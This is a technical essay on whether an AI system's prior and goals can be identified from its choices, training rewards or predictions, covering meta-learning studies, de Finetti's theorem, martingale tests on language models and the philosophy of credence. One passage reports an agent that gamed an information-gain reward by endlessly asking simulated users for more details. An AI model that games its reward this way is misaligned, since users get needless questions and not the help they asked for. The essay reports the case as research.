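Critics also say that the argument proves too much. A physicist could "explain" the universe with laws that just list every event, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. But physicists can get far by predicting events, whereas the pairs here all predict the same behaviour, and an AI system meant to serve people has to identify which part of the explanation contains their goals.

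The theorem and the degenerate pairs also apply to a network, since neither depends on the policy being human. The conjecture applies less well, because it relies on the everyday judgements people make about one another's mistakes, and we have no comparable judgements about networks. For a robot built by solving an assistance game, the correct explanation may also be very short.

We could fix the planner by assuming that the network maximises expected utility. This still allows the second degenerate pair, as the trivial utility that makes any policy optimal, and even if we exclude that, we can still rescale the prior against the stakes. An assistant that gives "cheap" 99 times the weight of "fast" could have a prior of 0.99 with equal stakes, or a prior of 0.5 with stakes of 99 to 1. Simplicity doesn't favour either description, because each needs one unusual number. For an assistant with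 equal weights, the simplest description is a prior of 0.5 with equal stakes, which would be wrong if its designer had programmed the confident assistant. We could always choose the uniform prior because it is simple, but as Baccelli observes, every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms would then have the same beliefs.

The most promising reply is that designers know more about a network than its policy, since they have its code, weights and training records. Commenting on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of a human brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a function from the brain's state to its beliefs, preferences and biases. Designers already have a perfect model of their network, but they lack the corresponding function. They can test a proposed one by editing the internal state that supposedly holds the probability of "cheap" and checking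 whether the bookings change as predicted. But the bookings would change in the same way if that state held the stakes, or the product of the probability and the stakes.

We could take the rewards recorded in training as the network's utilities. If the trainers gave it 10 for the right ticket under either goal and subtracted 3 for asking, equal weights would then imply a prior of 0.5. This is less arbitrary than setting every goal's range to 1, because the rewards helped to produce the network. It still assumes that the network came to value what the trainers rewarded, which we can't confirm from the training records.

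## Does a network inherit its prior from the goals it was trained on?

Training records contain the rewards and how often each goal came up. If a network learns the best possible policy, at least, a short derivation supports treating those frequencies as its prior, even though nobody programmed them into it.

### Why average reward leads to Bayes' rule

Ortega and colleagues set out the general argument. In each round of training, the trainers draw a goal θ with probability p(θ), and a simulated user with that goal sends a message x. The network responds with an action π(x) and receives the reward u(π(x), θ). The average reward of a policy π is

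Σ p(θ) · P(x | θ) · u(π(x), θ)

where the sum is over goals and messages. The network sees x but not θ, so it has to respond to a given message in the same way whatever the goal. The best policy therefore picks, for each message separately, the action a with the highest value of

Σ p(θ) · P(x | θ) · u(a, θ)

where the sum is now over goals alone. By Bayes' rule, p(θ) · P(x | θ) equals P(x) · P(θ | x), so this is the action's expected utility under the posterior, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every action. The best policy is Bayes-optimal for the prior p.

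We can also see this by counting users. In the earlier example, where a mention of price raises the probability of "cheap" from 0.5 to 0.8, 500 of every 1,000 simulated users mention price, and 400 of those want the cheap ticket. Nobody has to calculate the posterior, because the rewards for replying to such messages already reflect that mix of users. Ortega and colleagues call data with this property "Bayes-filtered".

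In a longer conversation, the best policy also has to plan ahead, and the network needs a memory of what the user has said. The network's own earlier actions are not evidence about θ, since it chose them without seeing θ. The rest of the argument is unchanged, but it applies only if training finds the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption".

### Small networks that match the Bayesian

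Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on problems simple enough for them to calculate the Bayes-optimal policy. They trained small LSTMs, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next in a series of random observations. In the other four, it repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts (a two-armed bandit). Each episode lasted 20 steps and began by drawing the hidden quantities, such as a coin's bias, at random from a known distribution.

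Three of the prediction tasks involved coins and differed only in the distribution of the coins' biases. In one, every bias was equally likely, so the Bayes-optimal probability of heads after h heads in n tosses was (h + 1)/(n + 2). In another, most coins favoured tails, and it was (h + 1)/(n + 6). After three heads in three tosses, the first formula gives 0.80 and the second 0.44. The trained networks' predictions were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal ones in each task, so networks trained on different coins responded differently to the same tosses.

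The bandit results are weaker evidence about priors. A bandit can have several optimal policies, so Mikulik and colleagues compared the rewards that the network and the Bayesian agent earned rather than their individual choices. The rewards were nearly equal, but this shows only that the network played well, which it could do with many different priors.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the memory states that the two systems move through as observations arrive. One system *simulates* another if we can translate every state of the second into a state of the first that gives the same outputs and changes in the corresponding way after each new input. The researchers trained another network to do the translating, then measured the errors in the translated states and in the resulting outputs.

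The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate it accurately, probably because they kept distinctions that don't matter for the task. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same information about a coin, so the Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after both, but a trained network may be in different states.

On the bandit tasks, the translator could match even an untrained network's states to the Bayesian's with little error. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives each history its own state and so effectively stores the whole history, from which a flexible translator can work out the Bayesian belief. Being able to read a belief off a network's memory therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to calculate one. Matching outputs are better evidence than matching states, because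 nothing would make an untrained network respond as a Bayesian would.

A perfect match between states still wouldn't identify the prior. For a coin, the Bayesian's state is the number of heads and the number of tails, each plus a constant that depends on the prior. After three heads, the state is (4, 1) in the first coin task and (4, 5) in the second. The translator can learn to add or subtract the constants, so the states match equally well under either prior and only the outputs differ.

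### Harder tasks and larger networks

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on six kinds of task. Some of their networks learned only from reward, and others also learned to predict their next observation. Both types earned close to the best possible reward on most tasks, but the reward-only networks' states corresponded less closely to Bayesian beliefs.

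The difference in reward was clear on a task that resembles asking a question. One of ten options gives a reward of 5 and the rest give 1. An eleventh gives no more than 1, but the exact amount identifies the best of the ten. The optimal policy is to try the eleventh option first and then choose the one it identifies. The predictive networks learned this policy. The reward-only networks learned to try the eleventh option but did not consistently choose the one it identified, and with these rewards no prior makes that behaviour optimal.

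Nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy for very large problems. Researchers can therefore show that a network adapts, but not that it adapts as a Bayesian with the training distribution as its prior. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a large transformer that learned new simulated tasks about as quickly as human players. How well it adapted depended on the size and complexity of the set of training tasks.

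In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to cross a frozen lake using four buttons, whose directions they shuffled for each new environment. Training raised its success rate on the first task in an environment from 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. The larger gain on the fourth task shows that the model had learned to work out each button's direction from experience. A Bayesian who considered every shuffle equally likely would also improve with experience, as would systems with many other priors or none.

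A network may also adopt a broader prior than the one its trainers used. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained transformers to predict draws from urns, each with its own mix of 12 kinds of ball. To estimate a transformer's prior, they had it generate long sequences from an empty prompt and recorded the mix in each. When they used only eight urns in training, the estimated prior matched the training distribution.

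As the number of urns grew, the network's predictions after a short prompt became less like those of a Bayesian who knew the list of urns and more like those of a Bayesian who thought any mix was possible. Yet knowing the list gives better predictions in training. With 32 urns, the network resembled the Bayesian without the list early in training and the one with the list later. The implied prior therefore depended on the number of tasks and the length of training as well as on the frequencies. Similarly, an assistant trained on a few hundred scripted users might behave as though it expected users the trainers never wrote.

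### When training falls short

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments show how far a trained assistant can be from the best policy. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each correct block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. For the comparison below, the human's part was played by a network trained to imitate recorded players. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected.

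| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Human's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO, with memory | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO, without memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| Same, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| Same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, the reward was too noisy, because it also depended on the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about where to put a block was sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any.

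AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it, using one network with several outputs, or *heads*. The goal head gives the probability of each type of block at each location, another head predicts the human's next action, and a search procedure uses both to plan. The trainers know the true plan and train the goal head directly on it, not on the reward. Turning off the search after training made no difference to the results, so AssistanceZero's advantage came from the better policy it learned in training, not from extra computation during use.

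The assistant in the second row and AssistanceZero trained with the same set of houses and the same reward, so the derivation gives them the same Bayes-optimal policy and the same prior. Yet AssistanceZero built a quarter of the house, while the other assistant did nothing useful because it had failed to learn what the human's actions revealed. An investigator who saw only the inactive assistant could instead explain its behaviour with a prior so spread out that any block it placed would probably be wrong. The investigator might even think it was cautiously leaving decisions to the human.

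The goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without such a correction, a network's probabilities may depend on the order of the training examples as well as on how often each goal appears.

### Frequency and reward scale

Even a network that reaches the best policy doesn't have to have the training distribution as its prior. Trainers can trade a goal's frequency against its rewards, just as an investigator can trade prior probability against utility, because p(θ) appears in the average reward only as a multiplier. The following two training runs give every policy the same average reward:

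| | Run A: user wants cheap | Run A: user wants fast | Run B: user wants cheap | Run B: user wants fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of simulated users | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Book the cheap ticket | 10 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Book the fast ticket | 0 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Ask, then book | 7 | 7 | 4.375 | 17.5 |

Run B multiplies the rewards by 0.625 for users who want the cheap ticket and by 2.5 for the others. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, the best policy is the same in both runs.

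Suppose both runs find this policy, and even end with identical weights. An investigator could not then work out from the network alone whether its training distribution had been 0.5 or 0.8. The training records would show which it was, but they describe how the network was made, and the same network could equally have come from training with either prior.

The equivalence holds only if the network's input during a conversation excludes its rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistants meet this condition because their input contains only the state of the world and the players' actions. But in Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks, the input includes each reward. If a booking assistant's input also included its rewards, it could infer from a reward of 25 that it was in run B and that the user wanted the fast ticket.

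A goal head like AssistanceZero's would also break the equivalence, because it is trained on the goals themselves. Before any message arrives, it should give "cheap" a probability of 0.5 in run A and 0.8 in run B, if the training procedure weights every user's goal equally.

Trainers sometimes choose task frequencies for reasons unrelated to what they expect users to want, such as giving the network more practice, and those frequencies don't estimate how common each goal is. Ortega and colleagues suggest adjusting how often each task comes up according to how well the network does on it, to change its attitude to risk. The large transformer that adapted at human speed trained on an automated curriculum, which selects tasks as training goes on.

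Frequency and reward may affect real training runs differently even when the average rewards are equal. In a batch of ten users, the chance that nobody wants the fast ticket is about 0.1% in run A but 11% in run B. The reward for always booking the fast ticket is also noisier in run B, with a standard deviation of 10 compared with 5 in run A, and noise is what made PPO fail in Minecraft.

Some training algorithms also compare several attempts at the same task and divide the rewards by their spread. If each task is one user with a fixed goal, this cancels the factors of 0.625 and 2.5 but leaves the 80% unchanged. Run B would then push the network towards booking the cheap ticket without asking, as a prior of 0.8 with equal stakes would. Chen and colleagues also warn that a poorly chosen mix of training tasks can give a language model unwanted priors instead of teaching it to decide from context.

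### Inputs that training never covered

Suppose a user writes "my employer is paying", and no simulated user ever said anything like it. The network's reply to this message doesn't affect its average reward in training, so the derivation doesn't favour any reply. Knowing the prior wouldn't help either, because a Bayesian also needs to know how likely each kind of user is to mention an employer, and the training data don't show this.

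Ortega and colleagues point out that what the network does then depends on how it generalises, particularly for sequences longer than those in training. Mikulik and colleagues' networks trained on 20-step episodes and still performed well over 30 steps. But *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even with unlimited data and computation, an agent would learn to solve only its training task, and some new tasks are too different for any learning algorithm to handle.

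Kuo and colleagues tested a less drastic change. Their networks had to open one of two doors, one hiding a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The tiger could move, and the networks could listen for a hint about where it was, which took 1 off their score. They trained with hints that were right 70% of the time and were then tested with hints that were right 80% of the time. The predictive networks came close to the best possible score, averaging −15.9, while the reward-only networks averaged −25.6. Kuo and colleagues attribute the gap to the predictive networks' better internal representations. However, the reward-only networks had already done worse with the less reliable hints, so poor generalisation may not fully explain the gap.

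Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer to fit straight-line relationships. For a prompt unlike its training data, the beliefs they recovered matched neither those of a Bayesian who knew the list of training tasks nor those of one who considered a broader range of tasks. They don't know whether the network's beliefs really differed from both or whether their method isn't valid for such prompts.

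### Language-model assistants

The derivation assumes that someone samples goals, which doesn't happen during much of a language model's training. The model first learns to predict text. The people who wrote it had goals, but those goals aren't labelled in the data, so nobody can look up how often each one occurred.

Ortega and colleagues describe how something similar to sampling could arise without being designed. A network with a finite memory that reads a long stream of data must keep returning to at least one of its states. Each return starts a new stretch of data, and the state of the data source at that moment serves as θ. A language model might acquire something like a prior over writers' goals in this way. But the network's memory determines where each stretch begins, and Ortega and colleagues caution that trainers can't easily control what the network learns. People who write for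 the public may also have different goals from people who ask an assistant for help.

In a later stage of training, developers typically reward replies that human raters prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this gives the model no reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants, and that it discourages clarifying questions because the raters judge single replies. They propose using an assistance game instead. Developers would collect a large set of tasks written in ordinary language, have one language model play a user with each task, and have a second model judge whether the assistant completed it. Training would then have a distribution over goals, but that distribution would reflect which tasks the developers had collected.

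Researchers already train assistants with simulated users. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a simulated user and an assistant work together to answer queries, and the assistant learns when to ask a question. This training depends on how the simulated users behave as well as on what they want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this by testing their assistant on simulated users that differ from its own model of users.

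*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for getting information from simulated users. These users answered even vague questions by revealing the next part of their hidden goal, so the agent soon learned to keep asking whether there was anything else they would like to provide. Its constant questions could have been mistaken for deep uncertainty about what the user wanted. To stop the questions, the researchers changed the instructions for how the simulated users replied.

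## Can a network's predictions reveal what its choices leave open?

Choices reveal only the product of a probability and its stakes. But language models also predict the next word by giving a probability to each possible word, and developers first train them to make these probabilities accurate. If we know the rule used to score a prediction, we know the stakes and only have to find the probabilities.

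### Why a forecast says more than a choice

The usual scoring rule is *log loss*. A forecaster who gave probability q to what then happened loses −log q, which is small if q was close to 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. If a forecaster believes that a user will say "cheap" with probability p, but forecasts q, the expected loss is

−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

The expected loss is smallest when q = p. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.50 if they forecast 0.8, 0.69 if they forecast 0.5, and 0.64 if they forecast 0.95. A forecaster who minimises expected log loss therefore reports the probability they believe, whereas a booking assistant's question shows only that its probability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

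Trainers can still offset a goal's frequency by weighting the data, as they can with rewards. If 80% of simulated users want the cheap ticket, but the trainers count every message from the other 20% four times, the forecasts that score best in training are those for an evenly divided population. An investigator who wants to compare a network's forecasts with the frequencies in its training data therefore also needs to know how the trainers weighted the data.

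This reasoning applies to a model that only predicts text. Once developers train it to write replies that people prefer, the probability of a word also reflects how good the resulting reply would be, so the model's outputs are partly choices.

### De Finetti's theorem

A single forecast doesn't reveal a prior. Two forecasters may both give heads a probability of 50%, one being sure that the coin is fair and the other thinking it equally likely to have two heads or two tails. After the coin lands heads once, the first still says 50% and the second says 100%. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out more generally that a forecaster's uncertainty about a coin can be identified from whole sequences of predictions but not from one-step predictions.

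The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed when such a sequence corresponds to a prior. A forecaster treats observations as *exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on its order, so that heads-heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads-heads. For outcomes that are either successes or failures, de Finetti's theorem says that if this holds for sequences of every length, there is exactly one prior π over a success rate θ such that

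P(k successes and n − k failures in a given order) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ)

The right-hand side is the probability of the sequence given a success rate θ, averaged over the prior on θ. The forecaster behaves like a Bayesian who thinks some fixed θ governs every trial, even if nothing inside it corresponds to θ. This is still an as-if prior, but there are no free utilities that could be adjusted to offset a rescaling of it.

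The sequence must be able to continue indefinitely. Someone who draws two balls without replacement from a bag with one red and one black ball should consider both orders equally likely. But the second ball is certain to differ from the first, and no prior over a fixed success rate can produce that certainty.

Suppose a network predicts success with probability 1/2, then 2/3 after one success, and 3/4 after two. Multiplying these forecasts gives the probabilities of unbroken runs:

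- one success: 1/2
- two successes: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- three successes: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

By the theorem, these are the averages of θ, θ² and θ³ under the prior, known as its first three *moments*. A uniform prior, which treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has exactly these moments.

It isn't the only one. Suppose there are just two kinds of coin, equally common, with success rates of about 0.211 and 0.789. This prior has the same first three moments, so it leads to the same forecasts for the first three trials, including those after a failure. The two priors disagree only later:

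| Successes so far, with no failures | Forecast from uniform prior | Forecast from two kinds of coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.789 |

Each further forecast fixes another moment of the prior, and all the moments together determine it. A network that can read only a limited amount of text gives us finitely many moments, so a range of priors will always fit its forecasts. This range shrinks as we collect more forecasts, unlike the range that rescaling allows.

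Aswadi and colleagues use the theorem to recover a transformer's prior from the long sequences it generates. They tried their method on a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. The prior they recovered was close to uniform, and after a prompt with 5 successes and 27 failures, the recovered distribution was close to the correct posterior. But the method is valid only if the network's predictions stop depending on the order of the observations, at least in the long run. They say that nobody can yet prove this for a real trained transformer, and they don't know whether the method works for large language models.

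### The martingale tests

Falck and colleagues tested language models for the *martingale property*, a consequence of exchangeability. Given some data, a model's probabilities for the next observation should equal its probabilities for any later one, averaged over what the model might generate in between. With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, the probability of heads is 1/2 on the first toss. On the second it is 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail, which average to 1/2. A Bayesian's forecasts can't drift on average, because observations that the forecaster invents give no information about the coin.

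They illustrate why this matters with a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's average forecast for one patient changes as it generates results for other patients, the company's conclusion depends on the order in which it asks about them.

The study tested *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The models continued sequences of coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and written records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The researchers compared these continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model.

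With 50 coin tosses in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed, and failures were common when they generated 100 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed one bell-curve test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the reference in other versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's as the number of coin tosses in the prompt grew. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

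The failures over long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence because, as the paper points out, even a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model with a 1% chance of error at each toss would make at least one error in 100 tosses 63% of the time. The failures over shorter continuations are harder to dismiss.

A failure also rules out only one kind of prior. Suppose a Bayesian thinks the "coin tosses" are a person's attempt to write a random sequence, and that people switch between heads and tails too often. This Bayesian will expect tails after heads and will fail the martingale test. Language models learn from text in which order usually matters, so they may have learned to expect such patterns. The tests show that the models didn't treat the data as coming from one fixed θ, which de Finetti's theorem must assume to yield a prior.

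### Approximate Bayesians

Later studies examined how far models depart from Bayesian prediction and under what conditions. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models can't be exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data, because reordering the examples in a prompt often changes their forecasts. They measure the resulting extra log loss. After 256 coin tosses, it was 0.020 bits per toss for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. For comparison, predicting a fair coin with its true probabilities gives a loss of 1 bit per toss.

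This is good evidence that the models learn from the tosses, but weak evidence about their priors. The formulas for the two coin tasks that Mikulik and colleagues used give forecasts of 0.80 and 0.44 after three heads in three tosses, but 0.78 and 0.77 after 200 heads in 256 tosses. After that many tosses, a network with almost any prior can closely match a Bayesian.

Short prompts are more informative. Chlon and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with those of a rule that repeats the observed frequencies, and so gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared. The models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian's, especially when the prompt contained few examples. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* also found that models broadly follow Bayesian updating on coin tosses, and attributes most of their errors to poorly calibrated priors instead of faulty updates. Examples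 in the prompt outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five the model had given independently removed most of the drift. The settled probabilities meet a necessary but not sufficient condition for coherence. They may also differ from the model's initial probabilities, and only the initial ones affect its answer when a user asks once.

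Transformers' predictions match Bayesian predictions most closely when the models are trained from scratch on data from a known source. *Learning Source Structure (2026)* describes earlier experiments in which capable transformers tracked Bayesian predictions on the families of problems they had trained on, but sometimes departed from them on other families. Ordinary language has no correct posterior to compare a model's predictions with, so *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention (2025)* argues that studies of natural-language tasks can't distinguish Bayesian computation from learned heuristics.

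### Eliciting a prior by repeated guessing

Psychologists can elicit people's priors without long sequences of forecasts. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted their method to GPT-4. They told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, for example, they picked a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds each.

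If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, and the researchers generate each new age in the way the model assumes, the chain is a *Gibbs sampler*, a standard statistical procedure. The answers eventually follow the model's prior, whatever the starting age. For six everyday quantities, including lifespans and baking times for cakes, the most common values matched those from experiments with people. GPT-4 did better than people on the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate.

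Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether a recovered prior could predict new answers. When GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein causes a gene to switch on, its answers had a correlation of 0.86 with predictions from the recovered prior and 0.85 with predictions from a uniform prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error.

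For coins, the method recovered a prior that put most of its weight on coins that nearly always land the same way. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows how this could happen even if the model has no such belief. Suppose a model always predicts the proportion it has just seen, so that after 3 heads in 10 tosses it predicts 30 in the next 100. The researchers then generate 10 new tosses with a 30% chance of heads, which might give 2 heads or 4, and the process repeats. The number of heads wanders until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. A model that only copies proportions can therefore appear to believe in one-sided coins.

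Cui and Yu vary the starting point to distinguish a copying model from a Gibbs sampler. A copying model's chains end at all heads more often if they start with more heads, whereas a Gibbs sampler's results don't depend on where it starts. GPT-4o-mini behaved like the copying model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave results centred on a fair coin from every starting point. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at all heads. Cui and Yu attribute this to the procedure, not to a belief that coins always land heads. In the lifespan task, no model's results depended on the starting age. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin result could still reflect a prior.

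A model can pass this test even when the method recovers the wrong prior. Suppose a model has a uniform prior but always answers with the mean of its posterior instead of a random draw from it. After h heads in 10 tosses, it answers (h + 1)/12. Its chains still converge to the same distribution from any starting point, but the answers cluster around one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 instead of the uniform prior's 0.29. The two Claude models might therefore have broader priors than the ones the method recovers. As with choices, identifying the prior requires knowing how the model's answers depend on its posterior.

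### From words to wants

An assistant's training text contains what people say and do, but not what they want. A forecast of a user's words averages over the possible goals:

P("cheap") = Σ P("cheap" | θ) · P(θ)

The forecast determines only the total share of users who say they want the cheap ticket. If users who don't want it never say they do, a forecast of 50% fits a population in which half the users want it and always say so. It also fits one in which two-thirds want it and say so three-quarters of the time, since 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

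The difference matters when a user doesn't mention price. In the first population, this user certainly wants the fast ticket. In the second, there is a one-third chance that the user wants the cheap one, because (2/3 × 1/4) / (1/2) = 1/3. With the original payoffs, the assistant should book the fast ticket in the first case and ask in the second.

Several requests from each user would help separate these two populations. If users' habits are stable, the forecast probability that someone who has said "cheap" once will say it on the next trip is 1 in the first population and 3/4 in the second. With enough requests per user, such forecasts would determine the whole distribution of users' tendencies to say "cheap", by de Finetti's theorem.

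But what people tend to say can differ from what they want. Suppose that in the first population, a fifth of those who always say "cheap" would prefer the fast ticket but ask for the cheap one because their employer expects it. The share who want the cheap ticket falls from 50% to 40%, but the messages stay the same, and so do forecasts of them. Inferring a prior over wants from messages therefore requires a model of how wants lead to words, which the messages alone don't provide.

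*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) shows that what a system infers about a user's preferences depends on how it assumes people choose their words. Suppose a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is expensive. If the words serve only to pick out a flight, the choice suggests that the user may like expensive JetBlue flights. If people also choose words that describe their preferences, mentioning the airline suggests that the airline mattered, and the user may still prefer low prices in general. A system that allowed for both purposes was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than systems that treated language only as a description of actions. Lin and colleagues could check this because they had assigned preferences to the participants who played the users, but there is no such record for ordinary users.

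Actions have the same problem. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), language models recommended one of three flights to a user whose earlier choices they had seen. With simulated users, whose choices always followed their preferences, an exact Bayesian assistant was right 81% of the time after five rounds. It did much worse with 500 real people, whose choices didn't always match their stated preferences. With these people, some language models trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant did better than the assistant itself, which assumed that choices always followed preferences.

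The original language models did surprisingly well with real people after a single round, but didn't improve with more evidence. Qiu and colleagues attribute the early success to the models' priors, since many people prefer cheaper flights. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the models as often assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that accurately predicted which flights people choose would have the same success. Some of those people may want a faster flight but be unable to afford it, and the model could predict their bookings without distinguishing them from people who don't mind a long journey.

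Even with simulated users, learning to predict choices didn't produce the best possible predictor, which would have been right at least as often as the Bayesian assistant. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the users' true choices, it reached only 61% accuracy. The version trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant's guesses, including its mistakes, reached 76%.

A network that learned to predict the goals themselves, as AssistanceZero's goal head does, would not need a model of speech. But trainers have labelled goals only for simulated users. For real people, the nearest substitute is to ask them afterwards what they wanted, and interpreting their answers would again require a model of speech.

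## Can a network that never represents a prior be said to have one?

Suppose a booking assistant asks questions and makes bookings exactly as a Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 would, but nothing inside the network corresponds to the 0.5. Whether it has that prior depends on what having a prior requires. Philosophers have long disagreed about this for people, whose priors also can't be fully identified from their choices or read directly from their brains.

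### Two views of belief

A *credence* is a degree of belief, such as being 80% confident of rain. *Constructivists* hold that a credence is just a way of describing a pattern in an agent's preferences, so any agent that chooses in that pattern has the credence. *Realists* hold that a credence is a psychological state that exists apart from preferences and helps to cause them. Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* presents this as a disagreement about the direction of explanation. If the assistant's prior is 0.5, a constructivist would say this is because of how it chooses, while a realist would say it chooses that way because of its prior.

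The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is closely related to constructivism. Taking this stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally on the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can predict it reliably and extensively in this way, and he applied the idea to chess computers as well as people. He thought the patterns in behaviour were real, so an attribution of belief could be wrong. But he accepted that two different attributions might fit a system equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

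### Rewriting the numbers

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences which fit a set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Zynda's example replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, so that certainty becomes 10 and impossibility becomes 1. The usual formula for expected utility doesn't work with these numbers, but it does if we subtract each utility once from its product with the degree of belief.

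After a user mentions price, the booking assistant's probabilities of 0.8 for "cheap" and 0.2 for "fast" become 8.2 and 2.8. Its options are then worth:

- Book the cheap ticket: (8.2 × 10 − 10) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 72
- Book the fast ticket: (8.2 × 0 − 0) + (2.8 × 10 − 10) = 18
- Ask: (8.2 × 7 − 7) + (2.8 × 7 − 7) = 63

These are nine times the ordinary expected utilities of 8, 2 and 7, so the assistant still books the cheap ticket.

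Elliott argues that a realist can accept 9p + 1 as another way of writing down the same belief. Lengths can also be written down in different ways. We normally record them in metres and add the numbers when we join two rods end to end, but we could instead record each length as 10 raised to the number of metres. A one-metre rod would then be recorded as 10 and a two-metre rod as 100, and we would multiply these to get 1,000 for the joined rods. Physicists would have to rewrite their equations for stretched springs, but the springs would behave as before.

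Other rewritings are harder for a realist to accept. This table applies Elliott's classification to the same assistant:

| Degrees of belief in "cheap" and "fast" | What else has to change to keep the choices the same | Views that treat this as the same belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10p: 8 and 2 | Nothing | Scalar realism, structural realism, constructivism |
| 9p + 1: 8.2 and 2.8 | Subtract each utility once | Structural realism, constructivism |
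| 10 to the power p: 6.3 and 1.6 | Raise each belief to the power of the utility, then multiply the results | Structural realism, constructivism |
| p squared: 0.64 and 0.04 | Add an attitude to risk that takes square roots | Constructivism |
| A rescaled prior: 0.997 and 0.003 | Rescale the utilities under each goal | Constructivism |

A *numerical realist*, who thinks only one set of numbers can be correct, rejects all five. A *scalar realist* thinks only the ratios between credences matter, so multiplying them all by 10 is like switching from metres to centimetres. A *structural realist*, which is Elliott's own position, also allows changes of format, as long as the structure stays the same. A constructivist requires only that the preferences stay the same.

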